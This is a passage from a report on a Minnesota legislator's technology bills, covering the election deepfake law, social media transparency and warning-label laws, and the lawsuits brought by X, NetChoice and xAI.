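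The plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case. In their petition (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, 2026), they pointed out that the word "parody" was in the video's title and not in the video, and argued that only a video's realism matters under the statute, even if it carries a disclaimer. They have a point, because a label in a title can disappear as soon as someone reposts the video, as happened here. A federal court's reading of a state law also does not bind Minnesota's own courts, so the protection for labeled parody is less secure than it would be if the legislature wrote it into the statute.

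The Eighth Circuit refused to rehear the case in April 2026 without giving a reason. Provinzino had only denied the preliminary injunction, although MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* described the original ruling as a dismissal. The suit is still pending, and Kohls can offer new evidence of standing. It is now on hold for possible coordination with a second case, according to *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), an account by the plaintiffs' lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

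### *X Corp. v. Ellison*

The company that runs X brought the second case in April 2025. It argued that the law would criminalize harmless election speech, including humor, Fortune reported. It also argued that the requirements were so vague that platforms would take down lawful posts to be safe, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Elon Musk's X sues Minnesota over law to criminalize sharing election-related deepfakes* (2025). The company's other main claim relied on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

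This case also went to Provinzino. In July 2025 she put the constitutional claims on hold until the *Kohls* appeal was over but let the Section 230 claim continue, according to Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). On December 2 she dismissed that claim for lack of standing. The crime requires an intent to injure a candidate or influence an election, and X had not shown that it ever spread deepfakes with that intent. Its lawyer admitted as much in court, as MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reported. X said it mostly left users to correct misleading posts. The judge did not rule on whether Section 230 overrides the law, or on X's First Amendment claim.

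X then amended its complaint. In September 2026 Ellison asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that X still had not shown a credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. If the judge agrees, the constitutional question may depend on Franson's challenge, since both courts have accepted her standing. Her delay counted against a preliminary injunction, but the Eighth Circuit said she could still seek a permanent one.

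## What else has he done and said about technology and AI?

Stephenson was trying to regulate technology companies before he wrote the deepfake law. In 2022 a Republican colleague, Kristin Robbins, introduced House File 3724 to stop social media platforms from using recommendation algorithms on anyone under 18. These algorithms decide which posts a user sees, usually based on past behavior. Minors could have kept their accounts, but their feeds would have come from friends and from people they liked. Robbins said articles in the Wall Street Journal had inspired the bill. One described a test account, set up as a 13-year-old's, that received tens of thousands of weight-loss ads within a few weeks.

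Stephenson chaired the Commerce Committee, which approved the bill 15 to 1, and he defended it at the hearing, though he was not its chief author. Technology companies thought it too broad because "user-generated content" could include readers' comments on a newspaper's website. They also argued that algorithms send young people healthy, age-appropriate material. Stephenson compared that to opposing a ban on cigarettes because young people would lose the benefits of the filters. "I am very determined to take some action before it is too late," he said, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives. The bill never became law.

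The Age Appropriate Design Code, a proposal to make online services design their products with children's safety in mind, also failed. Accountable Tech, a group that campaigned for it, later thanked Stephenson by name, along with several other legislators.

### The Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act

In 2024 Stephenson wrote a broader bill, House File 4400. It drew on a report about how new technology affects people's well-being, which the legislature had ordered from Attorney General Keith Ellison. The report cited a study that found recommendation algorithms had supplied most of the YouTube videos people regretted watching. It also warned that a few very active accounts could dominate what everyone else saw.

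According to *Bill Summary H.F. 4400*, a nonpartisan summary by Hopkins (2024), the bill would have let users tell a platform what they did and did not want to see, and required its algorithm to respect those preferences. The platform could not have pushed other material at them simply to keep them online longer. New accounts would have started with strict privacy settings, which would mostly have kept a user's posts within the network they had chosen. Generative AI companies would have needed the user's consent to scrape those posts.

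Users could also choose a more protective mode without endless feeds, autoplaying videos or visible "like" counts. They could turn it on once for a whole phone or tablet, and it would come on automatically if the device had parental controls. Platforms would have to limit how much new or unusually active accounts could do each day, publish information about their algorithms and tell users why they were seeing each recommended post. Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, so users could not sue.

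Stephenson told the Commerce Committee that he wanted "guardrails" for an "almost completely unregulated, massively important sector of our economy". Ravi Iyer, a University of Southern California researcher who had worked at Meta for more than four years, testified about the privacy settings. He said people join a platform to talk to their friends and don't realize that anyone in the world may be able to contact them.

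Robert Singleton of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called the bill vague and "destined to lose in court". He expected platforms to hide anything that might conflict with a user's preferences, which would make people's feeds blander. Stephenson replied that he had drafted the bill differently from the state laws that courts had struck down, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives. Singleton had a point about vagueness. If a user asks for less politics, the platform has to decide whether a post about school funding counts as political, and hiding it would be the safer choice.

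*Minnesota Bills Miss the Mark and Could Leave Users in Dark*, a post on Project DisCo, a blog run by another industry group, complained that the bill treated any algorithm that sorts posts by preference as manipulative. This complaint is less convincing, because the bill would have left platforms free to sort posts by what users said they wanted. It was aimed at platforms overriding those wishes to hold users' attention.

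In April 2024 the House passed the proposal 70 to 61 as part of a larger commerce bill. Stephenson called its social media provisions a "bipartisan effort", according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *House passes commerce policy bill packed with proposed consumer protections*. The House had 70 DFL members, so the vote doesn't suggest much Republican support for the whole bill. But the bill also dealt with payday loans and coverage of gender-affirming care, so some Republicans may have voted no despite liking the social media provisions.

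Most of the proposal did not survive negotiations with the Senate. The controls for users, the default privacy settings and the limit on AI scraping all fell away, and the disclosure rules became law. The Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) lists what a platform must publish:

- its limits on how often a user can do things such as comment or send invitations;
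- how it judges the quality of posts and users' stated preferences, and how much weight its algorithms give to each;
- statistics on how much people use the platform, from light users to the most active 0.1%;
- how many notifications it sends, including between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m.; and
- the results of product experiments on 1,000 or more users.

The experiments rule could be the most demanding. A thousand people is a tiny share of a service's many millions of users, so the rule probably covers most tests a large platform runs. The act kept its title, but it now does more to inform Minnesotans about manipulation than to protect them from it.

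### The first NetChoice lawsuit

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, sued Ellison on June 30, 2025, the day before the disclosure rules took effect. It argues that platforms, like newspapers, make editorial decisions when they select and rank posts, and that the First Amendment protects them from having to explain those decisions. Paul Taske, one of its lawyers, said in the Minnesota Star Tribune's *'Speech-police regime'* (2025) that Minnesota was using disclosure to pressure companies into algorithm changes it could not order directly. Ellison answered that the companies had been testing "powerful and addictive new algorithms" on Minnesotans "effectively in secret".

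The group also says the law takes trade secrets without compensation and requires data from far beyond Minnesota, according to NetChoice's case summary (2025). The trade-secret argument looks strongest against the rule on ranking weights, because disclosing them could help competitors, or spammers trying to get their posts promoted. It seems weaker for the number of notifications sent at night, which there is less obvious reason to keep secret.

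Judge Nancy Brasel has the case, according to Law360's *NetChoice v. Ellison* (2025). She had not ruled by late April 2026, and no later ruling has turned up. Meanwhile, the legislature has added to the disclosure rules, and from July 2027 platforms must also explain how they estimate their users' ages.

### The warning-label law

In 2025 Stephenson proposed a simpler bill, House File 1289, which would have made platforms show a mental health warning and tell users every 30 minutes how long they had been on the site. Tabbatha Urbanski testified for it before the Commerce Committee on March 20. Her 17-year-old son had died after taking a pill he bought from a dealer on Snapchat. He thought it was Percocet, a prescription painkiller, but it was fentanyl. She said social media had also fueled his depression. A warning label might help with depression but is unlikely to prevent drug sales like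 the one that led to his death.

Stephenson said the average teenager spent 4.8 hours a day on social media, and that several studies had linked excessive use to depression, anxiety, eating disorders and self-harm. Zach Lilly of NetChoice told the committee there were no studies showing negative effects, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *House lawmakers show bipartisan support for proposed warning labels on social media* (2025). Ron Kresha, a Republican, answered, "That's not true." Kresha was right, though a link does not show that social media caused the problems, because unhappy teenagers may also spend more time online.

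The tobacco comparison that Stephenson had used in 2022 became his main argument. He predicted that people would look back on teenagers spending five hours a day on TikTok the way they now look back on smoking on airplanes. He said nobody could have expected tobacco companies to make cigarettes less addictive in the 1950s because "addiction was their business model", and he thought the same was true of big tech.

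In a 2019 study by Meta, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the study, although one of its own employees warned that this would look like tobacco companies hiding research, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Brief in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026). The tobacco comparison is weaker on the science, because smoking has no health benefits, while social media could both help and harm young people, according to the U.S. Surgeon General's 2023 advisory, which the same brief cites.

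The label became law in June 2025 as part of House File 2, a much larger bill, but the 30-minute notices did not. Minnesota was the first state to pass such a law. The law covers platforms with more than 10,000 monthly users in the state, and people of all ages must see the label (Brown, 2026, *Minnesota social media warning law faces First Amendment suit*). The label must describe possible harms to mental health and tell people how to reach crisis services such as the 988 suicide and crisis line. It stays on the screen until the user acknowledges it or leaves.

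It isn't clear how often people would see the label. Under the statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Mental Health Warning Label* (2026), it "appears each time a user accesses" a platform, but the state's lawyers describe it as appearing when users sign in. Many people stay signed in on their phones for months, so a court's choice between those readings could decide whether they see the label several times a day or hardly at all.

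The Minnesota Department of Health writes the warnings. It first offered companies a choice of messages, including advice against comparing oneself to "perfect" posts, but later replaced them with a single text. That text begins with a notice that the state requires the message, followed by a statement that "some studies" have linked too much social media use to anxiety, depression and harm to sleep, diet and body image. The text is more careful than Stephenson's own language, and it partly addresses a complaint in NetChoice's lawsuit that the law made websites present the state's opinion as their own.

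### The second NetChoice lawsuit

NetChoice filed that suit on April 29, 2026, about two months before the law was due to take effect. Its central claim is that Minnesota is forcing websites to deliver the state's side of a scientific dispute, and that the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to silence it. The group argues that the state can run its own public campaign or teach digital literacy in schools instead. NetChoice also objects that the label applies to adults, for whom there is less research. It gives the example of a 70-year-old professor who would have to click through the same warning a thousand times.

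Stephenson had answered the constitutional objection at the 2025 hearing. "The government can regulate speech if it has a compelling state interest," he said, and he could think of nothing more compelling than protecting children. The usual test also requires the law to be "narrowly tailored", as Stephenson had said about the deepfake bill, and a label shown to every adult is poorly suited to a law meant to protect children.

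The state's lawyers mostly rely on a different argument. Courts apply a much easier test when governments require businesses to give customers information about what they sell, as on food packaging. The information must be factual and uncontroversial, and the requirement must be reasonably related to a government interest and not too burdensome. The lawyers say the label passes because signing in to social media is a commercial transaction, in which people accept advertising and the use of their data in return for access. They cite a Maryland case in which a federal appeals court let a county make gun shops hand out pamphlets on gun safety and suicide prevention.

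NetChoice replies in its amended complaint, quoted in MediaPost's *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law* (2026), that the supposed harms are "the subject of intense scholarly and social debate". The department's new wording makes this harder to argue, since even a skeptic can accept that some studies have found a link. But an accurate statement can still mislead if it leaves out the studies that found little or no link, so the wording may not settle whether the label is "uncontroversial".

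MPR News' *Tech industry sues to stop Minnesota's social media health warning law* (2026) reports that Stephenson was "entirely unsurprised" by NetChoice's lawsuit. He saw "a very clear public health interest" and no First Amendment problem, and said big tech would fight anyone who tried to hold it accountable. A federal court had already paused a similar law in Colorado, so NetChoice's challenge may have been credible.

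The law took effect on July 1, but no labels appeared on the sites MPR News checked that morning for *Pop-up warnings on social media?*, although no judge had blocked the requirement. Ellison's office had agreed not to enforce the law while the court considered the state's request to dismiss the case, and said it would start enforcing if it won. NetChoice (2026) filed its opposition on July 29. The state repeated its request on August 12, arguing that there was "little risk that the Act will chill speech", according to MediaPost's *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate* (2026). No later ruling has come to light.

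### Other members' bills

Minnesota passed a stricter social media law in 2026. It requires parental consent for children under 16 to hold accounts and bans personalized feeds, endless scrolling and autoplay on those accounts. Robbins had wanted a similar ban on recommendations in 2022. Platforms must estimate users' ages from data they already hold, starting once a new user has spent 25 hours on the service within six months. The enacted text, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138*, does not list its authors, and it is unclear whether Stephenson had any part in it.

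Another House member, Jessica Hanson, sponsored the state's best-known AI law of that year, House File 1606. It targets "nudification" tools, which alter or generate an image so that it realistically shows an identifiable person's intimate parts. Stephenson's 2023 law punishes people who spread sexual deepfakes, while Hanson's lets the state fine companies $500,000 per violation if their tools make them.

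Three women told the Commerce Committee in February 2026 that a man they knew and trusted had made such images of them. He had done the same to dozens of others. Stephenson had given up his committee seats by then. The House passed the bill in April with one vote against, and the Senate passed it unanimously, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

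xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on free-speech grounds just before the law took effect on August 1. In September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it while the case continues. He called the constitutional issues "complex" but said the company had waited too long to sue, MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported. Delay had also counted against the challengers to Stephenson's election deepfake law. The state has asked Frank to dismiss the case.

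In the Senate, Erin Maye Quade of the DFL and Eric Lucero, a Republican, led work in 2026 on bills about children's use of chatbots, AI in health insurance decisions, and prices that algorithms set or help companies fix. Maye Quade, who had also carried the deepfake law in the Senate, called AI's harms a "five-alarm fire" in MPR News' *Slate of bills looking to regulate AI introduced at Minnesota Capitol* (2026). She said she believed the technology could do tremendous good, perhaps even cure cancer, but that companies had released it without safeguards. Stephenson may or may not share her views.

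### His statements on AI in general

Stephenson's known remarks about AI mostly concern deepfakes. In April 2024, he summed up his record for constituents in *Legislative Update* (Stephenson, 2024) without mentioning AI. He wrote that the legislature had "reined in big tech", described his social media proposal, and promoted his bill on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all legal content equally.

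A news search found no statement from him about AI in general, including catastrophic risk, the most advanced "frontier" models or the effect on jobs. The search did not cover his broadcast interviews or most of his newsletters, so he may have discussed these subjects there.
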